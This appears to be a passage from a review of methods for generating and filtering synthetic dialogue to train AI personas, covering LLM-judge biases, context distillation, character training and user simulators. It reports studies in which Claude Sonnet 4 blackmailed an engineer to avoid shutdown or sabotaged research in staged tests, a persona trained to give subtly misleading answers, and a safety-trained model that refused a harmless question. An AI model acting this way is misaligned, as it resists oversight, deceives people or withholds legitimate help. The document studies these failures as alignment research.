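The arithmetic depends on how well an LLM judge tells good dialogue from bad. In Lu and colleagues' negotiation exercise at Utrecht University, people's ratings of the human script's overall quality rose by about 0.027 points per turn on a five-point scale, and its lead over the fine-tuned Llama 3 grew by 0.029 per turn. These figures imply that the script improved and the model's ratings slipped only slightly, although Lu and colleagues describe the model as degrading. The script also had an advantage because its writers had written the other side of the conversation to fit it.

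The team then asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate the same replies. Without any examples, its ratings of overall quality correlated with people's at 0.52. The correlation was 0.63 for the human-written replies but −0.001 for the model-written ones. A filter for synthetic data has only model-written replies to rate, so on this evidence Gemini would have filtered them no better than random selection.

Giving Gemini six rated replies as examples raised the correlation on model-written replies to 0.66, but it was still only 0.06 for naturalness and 0.12 for fit with the context, two of the qualities on which the model fell behind as the conversation went on. These correlations are imprecise because each set had only 23 replies, and the true value of the one measured at −0.001 could plausibly be as high as 0.4. Gemini did better at choosing between the two replies at each turn. Over 50 attempts per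 pair, its preferences correlated at 0.66 with people's, but every pair contained one human reply and one model reply, which is not the comparison a filter has to make.

The judge faced a harder comparison in a study of hospital consultations. In *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) started from 256 real interviews with heart patients in China. They had Qwen3-32B play both the patients, with set symptoms, moods and ways of talking, and a doctor who followed a tree of required questions. GLM-4-9B scored each conversation, and those that scored below the real interviews' average were sent back for rewriting. The synthetic dialogues had therefore already passed an LLM filter. Three medical experts and DeepSeek-V2 then rated 50 real and 50 synthetic dialogues out of 10 on four criteria, including role consistency and text quality.

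| Rater | Real dialogues | Synthetic dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 9.67–10 | 7.51–8.49 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 8.78–9.18 | 8.40–9.06 |

The experts' scores for real and generated dialogues differed by up to two points, while DeepSeek's were almost the same. Part of the experts' gap could come from knowing which dialogues were real. Li and colleagues don't describe the rating as blind, and the experts could have recognised the real interviews because they had shorter sentences and varied far more in length.

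The paper also reports Cohen's kappa between the experts and DeepSeek and describes it as showing strong consistency, which is hard to square with these averages. Kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ how often they would agree by chance. On at least one criterion, the experts' average for real dialogues was 10, the highest possible score, so they must have given every real dialogue a 10. A rater who always gives the same score agrees with anyone else exactly as often as chance predicts. Kappa for those scores is therefore zero, whatever DeepSeek did. A strong kappa could still come from sorting the scores into broad bands or pooling the two sets, but the paper describes neither step. The averages are the better evidence.

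The experts' averages have a problem too, since raters may have graded each dialogue relative to the others they saw. In a separate comparison with cruder versions of the system, human raters gave the full system 9.17 to 9.56, about a point higher than in the comparison with real dialogues. DeepSeek's scores mostly matched theirs in that separate comparison. Both gave low scores to a version without personas or a workflow, and both scored the full system above a version without the filter and rewriting. But for a version in which a single model wrote both sides of the conversation, people gave 6.3 for following the clinical process and DeepSeek gave 8.8.

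Both studies make sense if LLM judges notice gross faults and miss subtle ones. The Utrecht model's faults were often gross. For example, when the customer asked for compensation, it answered "We can't give discounts", and only 5% of raters preferred that to the script. *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026) reaches a similar view of interactive stories. It finds that LLM judges are useful for coarse screening, but that they differ from people much more on how a story feels to play than on whether its narrative is correct.

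### Preference for familiar text

LLM judges also have systematic biases. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists biases towards longer answers, answers in a particular position and the judge's own text. Developers can correct for position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Self-preference is harder to remove. It is also harder to measure, because a judge that often picks its own answers may simply write better ones.

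*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the rank a judge gives its own medical answer with the rank outside judges give it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken the bias, and showing which model wrote each answer changed it by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as judges of sets of story constraints. Models had picked the constraints from a shared list, so the sets had no prose style. The judges showed no self-preference when they judged blind, but they scored a set higher when it was labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true. Together, the two studies suggest that in ordinary prose a judge responds to its own style even without a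 label. Dialogue always has a style, so a teacher is a poor choice to judge its own characters.

A different model from the same company may be little better as a judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour models from their own family, other models that behave similarly, and text to which they assign high probability. The Gemini judge in the Kurisu pilot may have had these biases.

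If a judge favours probable text, filtering could leave a smaller share of good replies than before. Suppose 5% of a teacher's replies are balanced and the rest are cold or over-sharing. If the judge accepts half of the cold or over-sharing replies, because they are familiar, but only a quarter of the balanced ones, the balanced share falls to 2.6%.

*LitReview Arena* (2026) found an extreme disagreement between experts and an LLM judge comparing literature reviews. The experts ranked the human drafts first. The judge rated human drafts at 310 and GPT-5.2's at 2490 on a chess-style scale, a gap that means it would almost never prefer a human draft. The same judge was moderately good at checking whether a review covered the expected papers.

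Running a judge several times doesn't reveal these biases. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) shows that a judge can give the same scores every time and still agree little with people.

### Which persona qualities a judge can select for

In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a judge of role-play must at least be able to tell who is speaking. They showed models a two-line exchange from a novel, script or video, with profiles of several similar candidates for the second speaker. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. But the test was hard for models by design, because they kept only items on which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer no more than 50% confidence. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026) takes the opposite view of model judges, citing work in which people identified personas poorly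 and models beat most people at predicting personality. A judge that filters training data is already told which character is speaking, so it doesn't have to identify the speaker.

Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) test something closer to a filter's task in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*. Their benchmark contains pairs of replies to the same conversation, with human judgements of which is better, so guessing would score 50%. They compared general models with RoleRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model (a classifier that scores replies) that they trained on people's rankings of five replies at a time.

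| Quality | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | RoleRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions in character | 82% | 71% | 94% |
| Building the narrative | 69% | 67% | 91% |
| Coherence over several turns | 67% | 67% | 83% |
| Staying in role | 66% | 67% | 80% |
| Changing scene smoothly | 66% | 68% | 91% |
| Engaging the user | 63% | 68% | 88% |
| Safety | 60% | 79% | 92% |
| Average | 68% | 69% | 88% |

The difference in accuracy matters more for a filter than these percentages suggest. Suppose that 5% of a teacher's replies are good, that a judge's scores for good and bad replies form two bell curves of equal width, and that the judge is strict enough to reject half of the good replies. At GPT-5's average accuracy, the judge would still accept 26% of the bad replies, and only 9% of the filtered set would be good. At RoleRM's accuracy, 36% would be good.

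RoleRM had an advantage on the benchmark, since its training rankings used much the same criteria and partly the same sources. A model can also learn to exploit a trained reward model. *Echo-N1* reports that leading general models judged human-likeness poorly, so a reward model was trained instead. The first version scored each reply without the conversation before it, and the companion model learned to sound natural while ignoring logic. A version that was also given the conversation worked better.

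Other results are more favourable to general judges. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores for role-play correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. *The Severance Problem* (2026) asked people which of two replies showed a named trait more strongly, and they agreed with the LLM judge 97% of the time. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.96 across tasks, and was 0.44 for the quality of answers that draw on a character's own knowledge. One author supplied all the human ratings.

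Much of this spread comes from what the judge has to assess. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people and three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate 300 replies from AI assistants. On individual replies, the people's ratings correlated with the model judges' at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, meaning how far a model keeps to the request and withholds its own judgement. People barely agreed with one another on deference either. Guardedness here meant caution with doubtful requests, which is easier to see than Kurisu's reserve towards a stranger. The model judges also relied more on length than people did. Across models, their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

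A further problem is that when a persona has to balance two values, the judge has to weigh them too. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 LLM judges compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and empathy. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons, so much of their disagreement was about which attributes matter. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. A judge with those priorities might well prefer the version of Marta who says "Of course you could!"

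Cao and colleagues point out that a rubric lists the criteria but leaves the judge to resolve conflicts between them. Asking a judge whether Marta is "both honest and kind" therefore gives it the same problem that the teacher failed to solve. A developer can avoid this by asking separately whether Marta told the truth and whether she treated the pupil kindly, and keeping only the replies that pass both tests. Cao and colleagues instead learned weights for the attributes from human and benchmark labels, which raised the judges' average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. For Marta, requiring both is safer than a weighted sum, because enough kindness could make up for a lie in the sum.

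A current LLM judge can probably select for qualities that a developer can phrase as narrow questions about the text. It can check whether Kurisu spoke a language she doesn't know, revealed her unpublished results or showed any curiosity. Two such checks can also remove the replies that fail worst on balance, such as those that are pure flattery or a plain snub. But a reply can pass both checks and still be a lecture followed by a compliment. Whether Marta's honesty and kindness sound like one person talking depends on naturalness and subtext, where the evidence for LLM judges is weakest. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) cites a 2024 study of creative writing in which LLM evaluations did not correlate positively with experts' judgements. To select for these qualities, the developer needs human judges or a classifier trained on their verdicts.

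People are also needed to check how good the judge is. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends using a small labelled pilot to decide how to sample and select. For a persona, people would label some of the teacher's own replies. The number of labels needed depends on the target. Suppose the teacher succeeds 5% of the time and the dataset must be 90% good. A judge that accepts 90% of good replies can then accept only about one in 190 bad ones. Showing that with 95% confidence would require the judge to reject every one of around 570 replies that people had labelled as bad.

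## Giving the teacher information the student will not have

A filter can only choose among replies the teacher has already written, but a developer can change what the teacher writes by giving it information the student will not have, called privileged context. Before writing Marta's answer about the conservatoire, the teacher might read a page about her failed audition, her contempt for flattery and the string trio that needs a pianist. The developer then deletes the page and trains the student on only the pupil's question and Marta's reply, so the student learns to reply as if it had read the page.

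This is the main way to avoid the circular problem that Liu and colleagues describe. The student imitates the teacher's output when the teacher has extra information, and with that information the teacher may write Marta well even if it can't without it.

### Training the prompt into the student

Let $q(y \mid x, c)$ be the probability that the teacher gives reply *y* in situation *x* after reading the privileged context *c*, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the student gives it without *c*. If the teacher writes the replies, the loss is

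$$L_{\text{off}} = -\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x, c)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

If the student writes them and the teacher scores each token, it is

$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) describes both forms when the teacher and student are the same model and only the teacher receives *c*.

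The imitation bound still applies, but it is now set by how well the teacher does with the page. Suppose the teacher balances honesty and kindness in 5% of Marta's replies without the page and in 60% with it. A student that matches the informed teacher exactly will reach 60% without the page, twelve times the teacher's unaided rate.

The new information comes from the people who wrote *c*. They might write a 300-word page about Marta, which the teacher can apply to thousands of pupils' questions, so people decide who Marta is without having to write her dialogue. If a model writes the page too, it contains no information that the model didn't already have, although it may still get the model to use that information.

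The technique is older than its use for personas. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced it as "context distillation", mainly because a long prompt takes up limited input space and requires extra computation for every reply. Distillation teaches a model to answer new questions as if the prompt came first, whereas fine-tuning on the prompt itself teaches it to produce more text like the prompt. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) compares distillation to typing a friend's phone number until it becomes a habit. According to the review of earlier work in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), the 2021 prompt contained fourteen conversations with a well-behaved assistant, and researchers were distilling short persona descriptions by 2022.

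### What the student cannot absorb

Marta's history is the same in every conversation, so the student can store it in its weights. Some privileged context changes from one conversation to the next. The best student then learns an average of the teacher's replies over all the contexts that could lie behind the same question:

$$\bar q(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose half of the pupils who ask about the conservatoire only want a reason to practise, and the other half want a career. A teacher that knows what each pupil wants has Marta offer the trio only to the first half. The student sees the same question from both groups, so it offers the trio to everyone half the time.

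In the original scene, Marta solved this by asking, "so what do you want the place for?" A teacher that already knows the answer has no reason to write that question, so its student won't learn to ask it. A model playing a tutor has the same problem if its prompt reveals what the learner has misunderstood. The safest privileged context for a persona is therefore information the character would have, rather than information about the other speaker.

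Other difficulties are more practical:

- The teacher may mention its instructions. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) searched training conversations for words such as "hint" and "secret" and found more of them as training went on, though the student hardly picked up the habit. A similar search could catch a Marta who refers to her profile.
- A finished answer can be poor context. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of work on reasoning problems, concludes that the information easiest to obtain is the least useful, and that a comment on the student's particular error works better than the full solution. For Marta, that would favour notes on her motives over a model reply.
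- The student may do worse if the context comes back. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports this effect, so a developer who trains Marta's profile into a student should test it before also pasting the profile into the system prompt.

### Open Character Training

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the training that large laboratories use to shape an assistant's character. They gave eleven personas to each of three small assistant models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). For each persona, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" for the humorous assistant.

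The first stage used DPO, with the teacher's replies as the chosen responses and the student's as the rejected ones. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, was a much larger model that received the constitution and an instruction to embody it. The student answered the same prompts without the constitution. Some prompts came from LIMA, which OpenCharacter also used. For the rest, the team wrote several prompts for each line of the constitution and used Llama 3.3 70B to extend the list.

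The two replies in each pair differ in character, but they also come from different models, and Curci and colleagues warned that a student could reduce its loss just by learning to write like the larger model. The student here must have learned more than that, because a classifier could tell the trained personas apart. GLM wrote the chosen replies for all eleven personas, so a student that had learned only GLM's style would have sounded the same in each.

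In the second stage, the student produced its own training data. It answered ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also generated 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, in which both speakers had the same persona. The team then fine-tuned it on all 12,000 texts. In one biography, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight principles that restated its constitution. The conversations were more varied than the biographies, and Maiya and colleagues found that including them reduced the repetitiveness that training on a model's own text can cause.

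To test how firmly the student held its persona, the team let the original, untrained model answer a question and then asked the trained one to "Tell me more". A student with a shallow persona would continue in the bland voice of the first answer. The classifier then predicted the persona from the second answer, and the first two rows below give its F1 score, where 1 means perfect identification. The other rows give the share of comparisons in which an LLM judge found the fully trained student more coherent.

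| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona identified, first stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona identified, both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than the same model with a persona prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than after the first stage only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

The second stage clearly made the personas more stable, although it added no new human writing. The coherence results are less certain because the judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which also generated the students' training data. A judge that gives familiar text higher scores would favour those students over prompted ones. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend human raters.

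They also measured which traits each model tended to choose. The model received two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and had to adopt one without revealing which, and GLM inferred the choice from the reply. The team ranked about 150 traits for each model this way. Before training, the three models' rankings correlated at 0.44 on average. After training with the same teacher on the ten-line constitution for a "loving" assistant, they correlated at 0.87.

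Maiya and colleagues report that the models mostly kept their general ability. With the two benevolent personas they tested, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about 7 points, while its score on a test of pronoun resolution rose by more than 10. The saboteur persona lowered Llama's score on the general knowledge test MMLU from 67 to 54, perhaps because its constitution called for subtly misleading answers.

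The choice of personas matters more than any of these scores as evidence about premise 2. Most of the eleven are manners of speaking, such as sarcastic, poetic or mathematical, that any current assistant can imitate on request. GLM could already play them, and the method moved that ability into smaller models. Two of the personas resemble the sides of Marta. The "flourishing" assistant is candid about hard truths, while the "loving" one is gentle and validates people's feelings. Maiya and colleagues trained them as separate models, and no persona had to be both candid and gentle.

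### A trait with a right amount

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested a disposition that a model can hold too strongly as well as too weakly. They wanted agents that avoid large gambles but still accept good bets. They defined how much a gamble *X* should be worth to the agent as

$$\text{CE}(X) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\alpha X}\big]$$

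with α at 0.01 per dollar. An even chance of winning $100 is then worth about $38, so the agent should prefer a certain $40. A 75% chance of $600 is worth about $138, so the agent should certainly not take $5 instead.

The constitution had 8 to 13 statements, including one that begins "I am risk-averse, not timid". Each student's teacher was a frozen copy of the same model, rather than a larger one. The teacher read the constitution and scored the replies that the student wrote without it, on 960 open-ended situations. The two Gemma students nearly matched their prompted teachers on the main benchmark, while the two Qwen students improved much less. But when Dhoot and colleagues reworded the tasks, for example by replacing numerical odds with words like "unlikely", the best of twelve students for each Qwen model chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time and beat their teachers. Selecting the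 best students probably inflates these scores a little.

Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better in all four models than procedures that began with "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. So a profile of Marta should explain that she thinks flattery is cruel rather than give her a rule for each kind of question, although nobody has tested this for fictional characters.

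The results are discouraging on balance. On questions where the two options were worth nearly the same, the larger Gemma student chose the cautious one every time. It had learned to be cautious but not how cautious to be, even though the constitution gave the exact amount. Training also made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which Dhoot and colleagues had not asked for.

### Teaching Claude Why

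In both of these studies, the teacher already behaved roughly as the developers wanted when given its constitution. Anthropic faced a harder case with Claude Sonnet 4, which in staged tests sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's research or framed somebody for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out to remove this fault with training data that the same model wrote.

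They first had Claude invent thousands of situations similar to the tests, sampled its replies, and used an LLM judge to keep about 10,000 in which Claude did nothing wrong. Training on these barely helped. They then sampled replies with extra instructions in the system prompt and deleted the instructions before training. The best instructions described an assistant that is open about its uncertainty, opposes deception, and argues against unjust rules but leaves the final decision to people.

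| Training data | Misaligned choices in the staged tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, Claude's default replies, filtered (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with instructions while sampling | about 3% |
| The same method with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, replies rewritten against the constitution (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
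| The same advice data without the rewriting of replies | 19% |

The assistant refused to do wrong in every reply of both the second and third rows, so a judge that looked only at its actions would have rated the two sets equally. But the default replies often didn't discuss the temptation, while the instructed ones explained why the assistant wouldn't give in to it. Filtering with Anthropic's preference model, which scores replies by how much people would like them, worked even worse than filtering with the LLM judge. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this model, like Claude, had a poor sense of the right behaviour in such situations. A filter can't correct a fault it shares with the teacher, whereas a written instruction comes from outside the model and needn't share it.

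The advice data worked best for its size. It consists of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude what to do, so they look nothing like the tests. Claude wrote a scenario, improved the user's message, and answered it under a system prompt that encouraged following the constitution. Another instance of Claude then reread the exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. The rate of misaligned choices rose only to 2% without the improvement to the user's message, but to 19% without the final rewrite, close to the model's starting rate.

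Claude was therefore like the timid novelist, who could fix a poor first draft. It had the constitution's guidance while drafting too, but for this dataset it also needed a finished draft to compare with that guidance. Kutasov and colleagues expect newer models could combine some of these steps.

In one randomly chosen conversation from the student's training data, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automatic defence should be allowed to shut off. Claude declines to name a figure, because the operators know the grid and will have to answer for the decision. But it suggests instant action for measures that are easy to reverse and human approval for drastic ones, and asks why an earlier automatic response caused a blackout. The reply is useful and deferential, so a 2025 model could write some kinds of value-grounded dialogue when it had the right context.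 But it also runs to several hundred words and reads like a consultant's memo, so Marta's pupil would have left.

The misbehavior seems to have come from the context, not a lack of ability. Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI another name. Kutasov and colleagues think that its safety training, mostly ordinary chats, didn't carry over to situations where it acted on its own, so it acted like the rogue AIs of science fiction. They therefore also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs, without any example conversations. In one experiment, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Such documents also taught the contents of the constitution better than chats did, perhaps because models learn most of their facts from documents.

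These tests measure what an agent does when tempted, and nobody rated how well the dialogue balanced values. The approach may also depend on Anthropic's models and details of how they were trained. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) used documents, context distillation and reinforcement learning to give the open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution. The model adopted the constitution's preferences but did no better on the test of agentic misalignment.

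### One small model as teacher and student

*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) applied the idea to fictional characters. The student was Qwen2.5-7B, and the teacher was a slowly updated copy of it. The teacher received a profile of about 2,000 tokens with the character's background, personality, expertise, speech and history, and the student received one of about 100 tokens. Sherlock Holmes's full profile covers his monographs on tobacco ash and his deliberate ignorance of astronomy, while the short one gives little more than his name, address, friend and temperament.

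The student held conversations of up to 40 turns with a simulated partner, and the teacher scored each token. The loss was

$$L = \sum_k \big[(1-g_k)\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + g_k\,D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\big]$$

where *p* and *q* are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token. The weight $g_k$ is near 0 where the teacher is confident and near 1 where it isn't. If the profile determines the next word, as when Holmes names a poison, the first term makes the student copy the teacher's preferred word. If many words would do, as in a greeting, the second term preserves the variety.

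The table gives scores from 1 to 5 on CharacterBench, a test of how well models stay in character. Every model received only the short profile during the test.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 3.00 |
| Distillation from a 72B teacher | 3.27 |
| Reinforcement learning with rewards for consistency | 3.39 |
| OSPD | 3.51 |
| OSPD on conversations the student did not write | 3.29 |
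| OSPD without curated dialogues | 3.38 |
| OSPD without the filter | 3.47 |

A 7B model given a good profile was a better teacher than a model ten times its size, so the teacher's general ability cannot be what limits the student. Most of the advantage came from training on the student's own conversations. Without them, OSPD scored almost the same as distillation from the 72B model. This fits the explanation that errors build up over a conversation. Between turn 10 and turn 60, consistency with the profile fell by 5 points out of 100 for OSPD and by 22 for plain fine-tuning.

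GPT-5.1 checked the student's conversations and rejected more than a quarter of them, although Xu and colleagues describe the method as needing no external teacher or reward model. This filtering made little difference to the score, and the gap between 3.47 and 3.51 may be chance, since each result comes from a single training run. The curated character dialogues mattered more. Without them, fluency fell from 92 to 72 out of 100, and the student repeated itself and left sentences unfinished. The profiles and most of the dialogues came from a collection based on 771 books, so novelists supplied much of the information.

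The privileged context was also mostly about facts. Before any training, Xu and colleagues tested the model with each profile. The full profile raised its knowledge score from 44 to 72 out of 100 and its history score from 43 to 69, but its personality score only from 66 to 79. The personality category included core values, and the student's short profile covered it too. In a sample of words the teacher was confident about, 72% were terms of special knowledge and 13% expressed a value. OSPD is therefore strong evidence that a student can learn what Holmes knows and how he talks, but much weaker evidence that it can learn to weigh his loyalty to Watson against his love of a dramatic reveal.

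On characters outside the training set, OSPD scored higher than plain fine-tuning, with 3.44 against 2.93 in familiar genres and 3.32 against 2.84 in new ones. Memorised details about Holmes can't help the student play a character it wasn't trained on, so it must also have become better at staying in character from a short description.

### An 8B model that taught itself to say goodbye

Giving a model a constitution and having it revise its own replies is not always enough. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried this on Llama 3-8B, using a method that Anthropic had developed on a model of about 52 billion parameters. The model answered harmful questions, criticised each answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. Zhang fine-tuned the model on 10,000 of its rewritten answers, then sampled pairs of new answers from it. GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer in each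 pair, and Zhang trained the model on about 5,000 of these choices with DPO.

The model became safer, with the share of attacks that drew a harmful answer falling from 71% to 42%. But its score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in two-turn conversations, fell from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of the loss in the second turn. Some replies also ended in a loop, with the model repeatedly wishing the user a great day and offering further help.

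Zhang traced the loop to the rewritten answers, many of which contained repeated emojis. The student had learned the repetition along with the principles. Claude's data could have had the same problem, but Sonnet 4 was far better at rewriting answers. Zhang concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but repeated emojis from one model are weak evidence for such a general claim. Xu and colleagues' 7B model taught itself successfully, although with the help of curated dialogues.

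Zhang's follow-up, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, supports the simpler explanation. GPT-4o-mini cleaned the data before each stage of training, removing loops, emojis and broken sentences without changing whether an answer refused or complied. Training then ran smoothly. But the paper reports no scores for the finished model's behaviour, so it is not yet known whether the loops went away or how safe and helpful the model became.

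Privileged context can also make the teacher worse. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a safety constitution to a copy of Qwen3-VL-4B and trained the original model on the copy's scores. The trained model beat the original on safety in 65% of comparisons but on helpfulness in 25%, where 50% would mean no change. When asked about a photograph of circus elephants, the original explained how trainers treat the animals and why people object, while the trained model began by declining to help.

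Wen and colleagues found that the constitution made the teacher's replies short and cautious, and that training with the reverse KL divergence then exaggerated the change. They argue that a safety constitution specifies what to avoid but not what a good answer would be. This is the over-commitment of premise 2, but here the developer's own instructions caused it. If Marta's page contained only warnings never to discourage a pupil, the teacher would probably write vague encouragement, and the student would write even more of it. To fix this, Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned the teacher on a mixture of cautious and fuller replies, after which both safety and helpfulness improved.

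### Which missing capacities this repairs

Privileged context works best for a skill the teacher shows only with the right prompt, because distillation can make that skill available without the prompt. *Teaching Claude Why* gives the clearest example. The same model produced data that hardly helped and data that nearly removed the fault, depending on the context it was given.

Giving the teacher extra information can also supply missing knowledge, as long as somebody writes the facts down and the student can connect them to the character. OSPD does this for expertise and life history. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* uses the same technique to teach facts from ordinary documents.

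Context helps a teacher demonstrate a suppressed skill only if it overcomes the suppression. Given a ten-line constitution, GLM 4.5 Air wrote sabotage convincing enough to make its students less accurate. But when Jun and colleagues instructed models to stay in character, their portrayals of immoral characters improved little, and a student trained on those portrayals would have inherited the weakness. In such cases, a developer may need to change the teacher's training first.

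A single constitution does not add variety and may reduce it, as the convergence of Maiya and colleagues' three models suggests. Variety has to come from many different contexts. Before Claude wrote any synthetic documents, Kutasov and colleagues had it list about a hundred document types and divide each into subtypes. They also banned overused names such as Chen and Sarah. A developer who needs fifty piano teachers would similarly have to write, or at least vary, fifty profiles.

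The method cannot help a teacher that lacks the skill, because no context will make it write a balanced reply. The circularity that Liu and colleagues describe remains only in that case, and even the 2025 Claude had the skill when the task was to give advice.

A developer could test fairly easily whether a current model is in this position for Kurisu. They could give Gemini the VEJA profile that the human writers had in the pilot study, have it draft and revise the conversations, and then train a student on those conversations with the profile removed. Gemini would write all of Kurisu's lines, so people would only have to write the few pages of her profile.

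## The human side of the conversation

A profile of Kurisu doesn't describe the stranger who talks to her, but the dialogue needs the stranger's lines too. In the pilot study, Gemini invented both speakers. Kuaishou's lab had one model play the character and another play the user. A model that plays the user is called a user simulator, and it is usually an assistant model instructed to act like a person chatting with an AI.

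Researchers can measure a missing capacity more directly in simulated users than anywhere else in persona training, because they can compare the simulations with millions of logged conversations between people and chatbots. No such record exists of how Kurisu talks to strangers. The difference between simulated and real users is called the sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics, where a controller that works in simulation may fail on a real machine.

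### How an assistant model plays a user

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model playing the user stays in that role. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in its role only 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. In another test, the user asks something like who sang "I'm a Nut", and the assistant suggests exploring unusual instruments instead. GPT-4o stuck to its original question in 71% of these conversations.

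The table gives results for two prompted models and for UserLM-8b, which the team trained to play the user. All scores are out of 100.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Human-written, according to an AI detector | 0.0 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Ends the conversation when the real user did (F1) | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
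| Stays in the user's role | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeps to its own question | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

Naous and colleagues' figures show that a stronger assistant is not reliably a better simulated user, and that on some measures it is much worse. GPT-4o did worse than its smaller version at ending conversations, staying in role and keeping to its question, but its messages were more varied and slightly more natural. The larger of two Llama assistants stayed in role less often than the smaller, but kept to its question more often. Given these mixed results, the paper's conclusion that better assistants make worse simulated users is a little too strong.

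### Training on the human turns

Assistant training masks the user's messages and trains on the replies. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model on the user's messages, using 343,951 conversations that remained after they removed near-duplicates from WildChat, a collection of logged ChatGPT conversations. The last target in each conversation was a special marker for leaving, because real users mostly stop typing. The model's prompt contained a one-line summary of what the user wanted. A fuller summary made the model repeat it, and without a summary a developer couldn't steer the conversation.

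UserLM-8b was trained from the base version of Llama 3 8B. The same training on the assistant version produced a worse simulator on most measures, with an AI detector score of 57, compared with 80 for UserLM-8b. The assistant version kept to its role and its question slightly better, so the base model's advantage was in how it wrote and when it stopped.

The team then had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 maths and programming tasks. It succeeded 74.6% of the time when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. This suggests that prompted users make assistants look better than they are, though some of the gap may have other causes. Naous and colleagues discarded any message from UserLM-8b longer than 25 words, since long ones tended to give away the whole problem. UserLM-8b also often added demands not in the task, such as a ban on Python's built-in min and max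 functions. No people attempted the tasks, so nobody knows which figure is closer to GPT-4o's success rate with real users.

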